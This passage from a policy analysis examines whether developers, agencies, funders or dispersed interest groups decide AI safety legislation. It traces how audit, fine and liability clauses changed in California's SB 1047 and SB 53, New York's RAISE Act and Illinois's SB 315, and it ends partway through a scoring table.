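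Several stalled measures would be hard for the partners to agree on. Licensing and shutdown powers let officials override developers, and liability moves decisions to courts that none of the partners control. A less familiar example is the duty to appoint a senior executive to oversee the safety framework. CSIS found that many of the texts it compared omit this duty, possibly because policymakers were reluctant to make individuals personally accountable and the industry pushed back.

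A coalition could also neglect harms that none of its members work on. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched technical documents from seven leading model series and the titles and abstracts of papers at major AI conferences. Both sources covered discrimination, harmful content, misinformation and malicious use much more than deskilling or addiction. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 conference papers addressed threats to cognition and mental health. Keyword searches can miss papers that use different terms. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute the gap partly to corporate incentives and industry influence over academic research, but this is their own judgment. Legislators haven't always had the same priorities, and in October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots, partly because of concerns about users' mental health.

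Developers' opposition alone could explain most of these omissions. The coalition view adds to this explanation only if agencies and funders can also block measures. If developers and an agency wanted a measure, but it collapsed because funders withdrew their evaluators, that would show all three were necessary.

### The same people on several texts

The best evidence for the coalition view is CSIS's account of how the nine frameworks came to resemble each other. CSIS concludes that the texts evolved together between the fall of 2023 and 2025, as the same participants worked on several of them, and doubts that other governments simply copied the European Union. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave input across the frameworks. Many of the same civil society groups worked on both the EU's Code of Practice and American state bills, and some of these groups shared philanthropic funders.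 Key state lawmakers also coordinated with each other.

CSIS names two people who were involved in AI policy in both California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code of Practice working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice chair of the Code's transparency working group and coauthored the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing the bill. Laura Caroli, who cowrote the CSIS report, has since become a political adviser in the European Parliament.

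This is good evidence of overlap, but it shows little about joint control. CSIS doesn't say how many people or groups worked on several texts, or who the shared funders were. Neither Bengio nor Bommasani represented a developer, an agency or a funder in these roles.

Some people have moved between the three groups. Holden Karnofsky helped lead Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board after Open Philanthropy gave it a grant in 2017, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center with philanthropic support, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the institute, later joined Anthropic. These examples don't show how often people make such moves or whether their former colleagues influence their decisions.

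Larger network studies mostly map working relationships rather than influence on policy. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps about 60 people and 40 organizations involved in developing language models, with OpenAI at the center. It shows a small, closely connected industry but has little on who makes policy. *What holds AI safety together?* maps coauthors on 200 AI safety papers, but even a complete map of coauthors wouldn't show who influenced a bill. One reader objected that 200 papers was too few, since a single training program, MATS, had contributed to about 185. The reader added that leaving out such programs might make universities look more central than they are.

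Funding can also connect the groups. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposed ways to make AI rules more compatible across countries. Google's philanthropic arm paid for the work, and the advisory group included two Microsoft employees, an executive from the American National Standards Institute and several academics. Faveri, Shank and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest. The report illustrates how an AI company can pay for policy work without choosing its conclusions.

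Funders may be getting harder to distinguish from developers. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 but expected to give $250 million in 2026. If foundations tied to developers become the main funders, an exchange among developers, agencies and funders may give developers another way to exert influence.

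### Shared knowledge or joint control?

The same people may appear on several texts because few others know the subject. In 1992, Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of recognized experts whom governments consult when they face technical uncertainty. In 2023, few people understood both frontier models and public policy. Governments in California and Brussels could have independently picked the same experts, who could have given both the same advice because they believed it.

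Critics reply that industry also influences what experts study and recommend. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), for example, argues that policymakers might read a 2024 policy proposal by Bommasani and others differently if they knew that some of its authors had conflicts of interest. This supports better disclosure but doesn't show that the conflicts changed the proposal.

Cases where the experts disagreed with developers help show whether the experts controlled decisions or only informed them. The California expert report proposed third-party evaluations, but the final SB 53 left them optional. Bengio argued that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The EU's Code made outside evaluation compulsory, except for models similar to ones already considered safe and for developers that can't find a suitable evaluator. The shared experts could get a measure discussed in both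 places, but they couldn't get all of it adopted in either. This makes them look more like influential advisers than members of a governing coalition.

### One coalition or several?

The number of opposing camps is also a problem for the coalition view. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes people worried about existential risk, accelerationists who want faster development, and critical scholars who focus on AI's present harms. It compares one influential text from each camp, so it shows that their arguments differ but doesn't establish that each camp is an organized coalition.

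The 2026 elections are better evidence of organized rivalry, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing networks. Trump's officials were divided too, so developers, officials and funders are all on both sides of disputes about regulation. Sabatier's framework predicts this kind of split, but the split is hard to reconcile with the view that the three groups govern as one.

Defenders of this view can answer that rivals may still cooperate on particular measures. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed federal testing agreements, which outlasted the Biden administration in renegotiated form. Atlanta's regime similarly survived changes of mayor. The testing agreements are the best sign of stability in the AI record, but they cover only about two years and one measure that imposes little burden, while Stone and Sabatier described alliances that lasted a decade or more.

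### What would refute the view

If a stable coalition decides which safety measures are adopted, its members should stay on the same side when the issue changes. A developer that works with an agency on testing should also tend to support it on audits and incident reporting, and the same funders should support both. If a company's allies on one bill regularly become its opponents on the next, the coalition isn't stable.

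Researchers testing for a stable coalition should leave out measures that nearly everyone supports. If two organizations each back 90 percent of such measures and decide independently, they'll still agree on 82 percent of them, both supporting 81 percent and both opposing 1 percent. If each instead backs half of a set of contested measures, they'll agree on only 50 percent by chance. Members of a coalition should agree on contested measures much more often than that, and there should also be evidence that they coordinated.

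The view would also fail if one partner proved unnecessary. If philanthropists stopped paying for evaluators and the testing program carried on unchanged, they had probably supported the program without helping to govern it. If an agency imposed a burdensome rule on all the leading developers and enforced it for years without their cooperation, that would show that authority was enough, contrary to Stone's central claim.

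## The case for dispersed bargaining among many groups

Pluralists argue that nobody governs AI safety policy as a whole, and that each law is the deal the interested groups could reach at the time. This view fits the mixed record of the other explanations almost too easily, so pluralists have to say which outcomes would prove them wrong.

### From interest groups to issue networks

In *The Governmental Process* (1951), David Truman argued that people with a shared interest organize when something disturbs them, so one group's activity tends to prompt another group to form. The creation of Public First to oppose Leading the Future fits this pattern. Truman also thought that members restrain their own groups because they usually belong to other groups with different aims. The OpenAI employees who objected to Greg Brockman's political donations restrained him in this way.

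Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) looked for a ruling group in New Haven, Connecticut. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had earlier asked well-informed residents of Atlanta who its leaders were, and concluded that a small business elite ran the city. Dahl instead traced who had proposed, changed or blocked actual decisions on redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. Few people had much influence in more than one area, and the main exceptions were public officials, above all the mayor. Money, votes, expertise and free time were unequally distributed, but people who lacked one often had another. Most citizens used only a small part of the influence available to them, so a group could gain power simply by caring more.

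Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that Dahl's method can miss power that keeps an issue from reaching a decision. G. William Domhoff reexamined New Haven in *Who Really Rules?* (1978) and argued that business leaders and Yale University had shaped the redevelopment program before the mayor took it up.

In *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), Charles Lindblom explained how dispersed bargaining could produce coherent policy through "partisan mutual adjustment". People pursue their own aims and adapt to what others do, without a coordinator or a common purpose. For example, a legislator might narrow a bill because universities object. Lindblom thought this process could use more information than a central planner has, because each group watches for damage to its own interests. His later argument that business has a privileged position partly corrected this optimism.

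Hugh Heclo's 1978 essay *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* described a looser arrangement than the iron triangle. By the 1970s, many researchers, activists, officials and specialists were moving in and out of Washington policy debates, often because they cared about an issue rather than because they had money at stake. Sánchez Querubín notes that Heclo saw this as a threat to democratic legitimacy, since these specialists became involved before elected politicians and the public did. The people who worked on both California's bills and Europe's Code of Practice look much like an issue network.

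### A law that nobody designed

An invented example shows how separate bargains can add up to a policy that no group proposed. A bill requires audits, doesn't protect whistleblowers and applies to universities as well as companies. Developers want to remove the audits, employees want protection for whistleblowers, and universities want an exemption. The table scores each change against the original bill.

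| | Remove audits | Protect whistleblowers | Exempt universities | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | +5 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Employees | −1 | +5 | −1 | +3 |
| Universities | −1 | −1 | +5 | +3 |

If the three groups voted on each change separately, every change would lose two to one. But the bill's sponsor negotiates with each group in turn and accepts all three changes, because no group will fight hard to avoid losing one point. Each group would have preferred a law with only its own change, but each is better off than under the original bill.

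A simple count of clauses would give every group a preference attainment score of 33 percent, because each wanted one change and opposed the other two, even though each won what it cared about most. Researchers therefore need to know how strongly a group felt about a clause as well as which side it took.

Bargaining can also leave everyone worse off. If each unwanted change took 3 points from a group instead of 1, each group would finish with 5 − 3 − 3 = −1. Each would still gain 5 points by pressing for its own change, whatever the others did, so they could all end up with a law they liked less than the original bill. People outside the negotiations, such as the public the audits would have protected, could lose even more.

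### Who else takes part

Many groups besides developers, agencies and large funders have tried to influence AI safety:

- **Trade associations:** The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represents technology companies, lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024.
- **Universities:** Several belonged to the AI Alliance, which advertised against New York's RAISE Act.
- **Unions:** SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047.
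- **Employees:** In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation.
- **Parents' groups:** In December 2025, more than 150 parents wrote to Governor Hochul asking her to sign the RAISE Act without weakening it. The advocacy group ParentsTogether Action helped organize the letter.
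- **Open-source developers:** Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face jointly raised concerns about how SB 1047 would affect developers who release their models openly.
- **Insurers:** In 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought regulators' permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI.
- **State legislators:** In June 2025, 260 of them, from all 50 states, asked Congress to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

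Even if insurers never lobby for a safety law, they could influence which safety measures developers adopt. A business that can't insure itself against harm from an AI system has more reason to ask the developer for evidence that the system is safe.

This list shows that many groups participate, but it is much easier to participate than to influence the outcome. The White House received more than 8,700 comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, according to Faveri and colleagues, and officials could have written the same plan without reading most of them. Some of the groups aren't fully independent of developers. Trade associations depend on fees from companies, and the AI Alliance included Meta and IBM as well as universities.

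### The people who don't organize

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) challenged Truman's assumption that people with a shared interest will organize. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people and would cost five developers $100 million each. The public would gain $1 billion and the developers would lose $500 million, yet each developer has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule. A citizen who gives $10 to the campaign for the rule barely changes its chances, and would benefit without giving if other people's donations got it adopted.

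Public opinion on AI has partly followed Olson's logic. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Leicht observed that people tended to support safety regulation when pollsters asked about it, but didn't mention AI safety when asked which issues mattered most to them. Politicians had little to gain from acting on support that wouldn't change many votes.

Pluralists can reply that diffuse interests do sometimes organize, because someone else pays. In a survey published in 1983, the political scientist Jack Walker found that most citizen groups had started with money from outside patrons, such as foundations and wealthy individuals. Philanthropists have done the same for many AI safety groups. Pluralists who answer Olson this way concede something to the funder view, because a diffuse interest then needs a patron who shares it.

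E. E. Schattschneider raised a related objection in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He guessed that about 90 percent of people couldn't get into what he called the pressure system, which business and the well-off dominated. But he also thought a group losing a private dispute could recover by making it public, because bystanders who join in may change the balance. The parents who wrote to Hochul were trying to do this, which works only if enough bystanders care.

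### Who wins when groups disagree

Two large American studies tested how closely policy outcomes follow the wishes of ordinary citizens, the affluent and organized groups. Neither covered AI, and both used data from before the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which led to super PACs.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a proposed policy change. They estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded the positions of 43 major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years.

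Each set of preferences predicted policy when Gilens and Page considered it alone. When they put all three in one statistical model, the estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for middle-income citizens. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence, but not that these citizens always lose. In a later exchange, Gilens stressed in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that citizens can get a policy they like because more influential people happen to want it too.

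The two income groups wanted such similar things that it is hard to separate their influence. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.94 in the original survey data. Bashir (2015) found only 185 questions on which the groups' average preferences were on opposite sides, and middle-income citizens got their way on 47 percent of them. This nearly even split doesn't show equal influence, because middle-income citizens more often wanted to keep the existing policy, and some of their wins may have come from Congress's tendency to do nothing.

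Bashir also ran a simulation that suggested Gilens and Page's method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. This part of the criticism is weaker because Bashir kept only about 5 percent of the artificial datasets, chosen to resemble the original study's simpler results. When Gilens reran the simulation without that filter and without reducing the outcome to yes or no, fewer than 1 percent of the datasets gave average citizens an estimate near zero.

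The newest criticism comes from Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. In earlier work, Gilens tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns shows that this can create Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within two sets of data disappears when they are combined. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog gave an illustration. Suppose 30 percent of the poor and 70 percent of the rich favor one policy, and the figures are reversed for another. If officials give both groups equal weight, the two policies have the same chance of passing. A researcher who looked only at these two policies would find that neither group's support made a difference.

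Enns then compared interest groups with the public as a whole and found that both predicted policy, with estimates of 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for interest groups on a common scale. When he split up the groups, the estimate was 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. These results support pluralism better than the original study did, but they still show a tilt toward business. The tilt may exist because there are more business groups, since Gilens and Page reported that the two types had roughly equal influence after adjusting for how many of each there were. If so, Schattschneider's objection about who gets organized is stronger than the claim that officials favor business over equally organized opponents.

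Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, accepted the methodological point but doubted that it changes the political conclusion much, because policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did were still more likely to pass. Enns replied that this might not be an advantage for the affluent, because such policies were more likely to pass even when most affluent people opposed them. These data are also of little use for studying the very rich. The 90th percentile was a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to that of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The founders and investors who finance AI super PACs are far above that level.

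Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew their issues from lobbying instead of opinion polls. They asked randomly selected lobbyists which federal issue they had worked on most recently, then followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years. They identified 214 sides, each made up of people and groups seeking the same outcome. About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Wealthy and poorer organizations often worked on the same side, so money was less unequal between sides than individual budgets would suggest.

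The Progressive Policy Institute objected that a 40 percent success rate is very high in Washington, where opposing forces often fight each other to a stalemate. Baumgartner and colleagues' data also cover only issues on which someone had already begun lobbying. According to a Cato Institute review, they found that the concerns of the poor were missing from the congressional agenda, so money may help get an issue debated even if it doesn't decide who wins. Baumgartner (2008) pointed out in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* that existing policy reflects earlier victories. A company that won its fight years ago may now need to spend very little.

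Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasted Gilens and Page's finding that organized groups matter with Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that those groups' money mostly doesn't. The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Gilens and Page counted the prominent groups on each side but not what they spent, while Baumgartner and colleagues compared the resources of everyone who took part. A side could therefore gain more from recruiting another prominent group than from doubling its lobbying budget.

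Both studies found that policy is hard to change. In Gilens and Page's data, even changes favored by at least 80 percent of affluent Americans happened only 52 percent of the time. For AI, this inertia favored developers who wanted no law, because there were few AI laws at first. Once a state has an AI law, inertia helps the groups that want to keep it.

### When one industry dominates

James Q. Wilson's typology, which he set out most fully in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), explains why pluralism might describe one measure well and another badly. The difference depends on whether a few people or many would bear a measure's costs, and whether a few or many would receive its benefits.

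Wilson expected "client politics" when a few people benefit and the costs are spread thinly. The beneficiaries dominate because nobody else has much reason to object. When the costs and benefits both fall on small groups, those groups fight each other in "interest-group politics". Measures that cost a few people a lot and benefit nearly everyone a little require "entrepreneurial politics", in which someone rallies a public that wouldn't organize by itself, as Ralph Nader did for car safety. When costs and benefits are both widely spread, the result is "majoritarian politics", which depends mainly on public opinion and leaders' beliefs.

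| Measure | Who mainly pays | Who mainly benefits | Type of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | A few developers, at modest cost | The public | Entrepreneurial |
| Third-party audit | A few developers | The public and audit firms | Entrepreneurial, with some interest-group politics |
| AI-specific liability | Developers and their insurers | Injured people and their lawyers | Interest-group |
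| Federal testing of models | Taxpayers | Developers and the public | Mostly client |

No measure here is clearly majoritarian, because nearly every duty that would make AI safer falls on a handful of companies. Most of the contested measures are therefore entrepreneurial and depend heavily on legislators such as Scott Wiener and Alex Bores. A measure with a weak public campaign can still pass if it provokes little political opposition. Leicht describes how such measures can pass Congress quietly with support from both parties, while more politically difficult ones give one party a reason to turn them into a public fight. That should favor safety frameworks over audits and shutdown duties.

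Wilson's categories depend on what people expect a measure to do, and people may disagree about that. Licensing is client politics if it protects OpenAI from competitors, as Stigler's theory implies, but entrepreneurial politics if it mainly restricts OpenAI. Researchers therefore have to classify a measure before they know who won.

### Bargaining or disorder

If dispersed bargaining decides policy, different groups should win on different contested measures. Developers might defeat an audit requirement but lose to employees on whistleblower protection or to officials on export controls. Final laws should combine clauses from several groups and match no group's original proposal. When a new group joins the negotiations, the clause it cares about should change in its favor while the rest of the bill stays much the same.

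However many groups took part, pluralism would be hard to defend if the same actor kept winning the most important contested clauses while everyone else won only small concessions. It would also lose support if well-organized groups without much money never got a burdensome clause past the developers.

These predictions also distinguish bargaining from disorder. In a disorderly process, accidents such as a missed deadline or a crowded calendar would settle the outcome, and fighting hard over a clause would not improve a group's chances of winning it. Suppose researchers found ten clauses, each strongly important to only one group and each with an even chance of going that group's way by accident. The interested groups would win eight or more only about 5 percent of the time. Such a result across several laws would be good evidence of bargaining, as long as legislators had negotiated the clauses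 separately instead of copying them from another state.

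## Whose demands the California, New York and Illinois laws met

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois worked from closely related drafts but settled some of the most disputed clauses differently. Their successive drafts are therefore a better test of the five explanations than the finished laws.

The third-party audit is the most useful clause to follow. Legislators in all three states tried to make it compulsory, and only Illinois succeeded.

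### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 went well beyond safety frameworks and, according to CSIS, even placed duties on auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. In August Wiener removed the agency and narrowed the power to sue. This is unusually good evidence of a company changing a bill, because the request came first and Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions. After the changes, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

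The legislature passed SB 1047 over the opposition of three of the largest developers, and only Newsom's veto stopped it. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he was considering the industry's structural power. He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only very large models and reserves its heaviest duties for the biggest companies, so this objection can't fully explain why he accepted one bill and rejected the other. SB 53 also demanded much less of developers than SB 1047 did.

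Newsom's expert group supported outside testing in its June 2025 report. Wiener added a compulsory audit to SB 53 the following month, so the report probably encouraged him, but the final text did not include the audit.

San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that late amendments also cut the fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and loosened incident reporting. Under the final wording, for example, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Technology lobbyists had told Wiener they disliked the early drafts. The newspaper requested records that might have shown who asked for each change, but Wiener didn't respond, and legislative officials withheld the documents under an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

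The companies' public statements fill only part of the gap. Anthropic, which had spent $200,000 lobbying over SB 53, endorsed it on September 8, three days after the major amendments. It was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly before it passed. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August asking California to treat developers as compliant if they followed the EU's Code of Practice or had a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a much narrower version, which lets developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

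The late amendments moved SB 53 toward what developers wanted, but Wiener had his own reason to accept them. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and another veto would have left Wiener without a law.

### New York's audit disappeared before the governor acted

Published accounts disagree about who removed the audit requirement from New York's RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists it among the provisions that Governor Hochul's amendments dropped. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also says that the state passed an audit requirement and then quietly removed it.

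The bill texts contradict both accounts. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced on March 27, required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The version that passed, also published by the Senate, has no audit clause. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, legislators amended the bill on June 3 and June 9, and the Senate passed it on June 12. Legislators therefore removed the audit requirement in early June, six months before Hochul's rewrite. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also attributes the removal to an earlier amendment.

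The date rules out the super PAC Leading the Future, which didn't launch until August, and the disputed fundraisers for Hochul, which took place in the fall. A more plausible cause is a letter to legislative leaders that R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Its signatories included NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and other technology trade groups, along with free-market think tanks. They objected to the audit, citing its clause number, and argued that annual reviews would delay new models and hurt small developers most.

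Two of the letter's other complaints also match changes in the text:

- **Fines:** The signatories objected to fines based on a company's spending on computing power. The first draft allowed fines of up to 5 percent of that spending for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The passed version set fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million.
- **Misuse by others:** The signatories said developers couldn't foresee everything that third parties might do with a model. The first draft held a developer responsible if its activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The passed version also required that the misuse be reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

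The change in fines helped only companies that have spent more than $200 million on computing power. At that level, the old limits of 5 and 15 percent of spending equal the new limits of $10 million and $30 million. For a company that has spent $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

Three of the trade groups' specific complaints match specific changes to the bill, which is fairly good evidence that the groups had influence, although others may have made the same arguments privately. The whistleblower section was also removed, but the letter's only complaint related to it was about fines that rose with the number of employees. The bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said existing labor law already covered most of what the section protected.

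Legislators still refused the letter's main request, to abandon the approach. They kept a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

### Hochul's rewrite

Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that in December 2025 Governor Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with California's SB 53. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on that condition on December 19 and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

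The final version dropped the sponsors' ban on releasing dangerous models. The sponsors also wanted coverage to depend on how much a developer spent on computing power, but the final version uses annual revenue, so a heavily funded company with few sales can escape the main duties. It also leaves out smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, and no longer requires developers to report most incidents that reveal a danger before anyone is harmed.

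But City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, required safety plans to describe measures in detail and created a new oversight office. Cooley adds that this office can write further rules, a power that California's law doesn't give its regulator.

Two of the disputes were over numbers. Legislators wanted a maximum fine of $30 million for repeat violations, Hochul proposed $1 million, and they settled on $3 million. She got $27 million of the $29 million difference, or 93 percent. Legislators wanted a reporting deadline of three days and Hochul proposed 15. The law sets it at three, so she got none of that difference. Averaging the two results would be misleading, because it would treat the fine and the deadline as equally important.

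Industry had worked for this outcome. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads and sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. Ron Conway, the Leading the Future donor, and Julie Samuels, president of the trade group Tech:NYC, helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco. The week the bill was rewritten, Leading the Future released its first ad attacking Bores. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the super PAC had scared the governor.

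Supporters of the bill also raised money for Hochul. Bores cohosted an event that brought in nearly $250,000 for her campaign, but she still rejected much of his bill. Her spokesperson said donations have no effect on her decisions. Because both sides raised money for her, the fundraisers alone can't explain which side she favored.

The evidence about what industry wanted is also mixed. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that AI companies and startups had urged the state to follow SB 53 more closely. Dayen noted in The American Prospect that a Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times the same. But Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had sought, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

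These reports are compatible, since a group can want a bill to move toward California's law without wanting an exact copy. Lapowsky's sources disliked the rewrite and had reason to blame the tech lobby, so their statement that Hochul went beyond the lobby's requests is fairly credible. It suggests she had aims of her own, perhaps a single standard for both states or a quick end to the dispute. The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told the Public Press that her office had insisted on California's approach and that he couldn't persuade her staff otherwise. He also said venture capitalists had put a lot of pressure on the negotiations.

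Most likely, Hochul chose the terms and industry lobbying made a weaker law more attractive to her. The evidence doesn't show whether she would have proposed the same terms without the lobbying.

### Why Illinois kept its audit

OpenAI and Anthropic began the 2026 Illinois session on opposite sides. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported SB 3444. Under the bill, a developer with a published safety plan would not be liable if its model caused 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which combined public safety plans and incident reporting with liability for some harms to children.

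Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315, announced on May 13, included a compulsory audit, and both companies testified in support. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that OpenAI wanted states to agree on a national standard for the most capable models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. In less than two months, OpenAI had gone from backing a liability shield to endorsing an audit.

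The trade groups TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress objected to the Illinois bill or its audit requirement. Chamber of Progress lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The partners may not all have opposed the bill. Google, xAI and Meta didn't immediately respond to questions about it, according to an NBC News report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

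NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) made the most detailed case against the audit requirement. The bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody had agreed on any for frontier model safety, and there was no licensing system for auditors or established method. NetChoice proposed that the state first commission a study of whether qualified auditors existed. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network objected that audits would be expensive for startups with few lawyers. The requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but Kudon argued that more companies would pass that threshold as the industry grew.

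The sponsors had looked into the supply of auditors. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Representative Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the House, said small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. NYU Stern argued that the delay until 2028 would give auditors time to develop their methods, and that a guaranteed market would encourage them to do so. NetChoice was right that standards were missing, but this might make the audit too easy rather than impossible, because a developer could hire a firm that does a superficial one.

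Illinois's amendments are easier to trace than California's. On May 13 the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Within a week, amendments specified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit had to cover and how it should protect confidential information. Schweikert says the state emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans asked for changes. She names them together, so most of the changes can't be credited to any one of them, but the timing suggests that Curran's complaint helped produce the rule on auditors' qualifications.

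After the bill passed, NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026) asked Governor Pritzker to veto it or at least send it back without the audit. He could have sent it back with only the audit removed, but he signed it unchanged. His power to block it was weak in any case, because it had passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, far more than the three-fifths needed to override a veto.

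### What the Illinois audit checks

In the surviving audit, the auditor checks only whether a developer has complied with the act, which mostly means following its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't test the model or decide whether the framework is good enough.

If a developer's framework promises to test a model for bioweapons risks once a year, the developer passes an audit by running the test every year, even if most experts would want one every month. An auditor also can't find a breach if the promise is too vague. NYU Stern points out that some existing frameworks say only that a company "may" seek outside advice.

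New York's original audit would have been more demanding, though it looks similar. The auditor would have had to check compliance with every duty in the same section, including the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. That would have meant judging the model's safety as well as the company's paperwork.

Gounardes tried again with a new bill on May 15, 2026, two days after SB 315 was announced in Illinois. The bill follows the modest approach but is stricter (New York State Senate, 2026).

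| | New York bill as introduced, 2025 | Illinois law, 2026 | New York follow-up bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, including the release ban | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework, plus internal controls | Compliance with the framework, whether it is clear enough to check, and whether public statements match the findings |
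| Who may audit | A third party following best practices | A competent firm with no financial stake in the developer, or the reverse | The same ban on financial ties, plus state accreditation from 2029 |
| Who publishes the results | Developer | Developer | Auditor, in summary |
| Outcome | Removed in June 2025 | Signed in July 2026 | Introduced in May 2026 |
| Source | New York State Senate | Skadden, Crowell & Moring | New York State Senate |

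Two California bills first introduced in 2025 take a different approach to the shortage of trusted auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state approve private organizations to certify developers' safety practices, and its first version offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on their independence. As first written, the bills would have met part of NetChoice's objection without requiring frontier developers to undergo audits, which NetChoice opposed.

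Illinois's audit requirement was weaker than New York's, started later, and had the support of two leading developers. Three states are too few to show which of these differences kept the clause in the law.

### Scoring the demands

The table applies preference attainment to eight disputed provisions. "Match" means an actor got the outcome it had asked for, and "miss" means it didn't. "Late match" means the actor first publicly backed the outcome after the bill's sponsor had settled on it. A dash means there is no clear record of the actor's position.

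| Provision | Outcome | Developers | Trade groups | Governor | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown duty, California SB 1047 | Rejected | Match | Match | Match | Miss |
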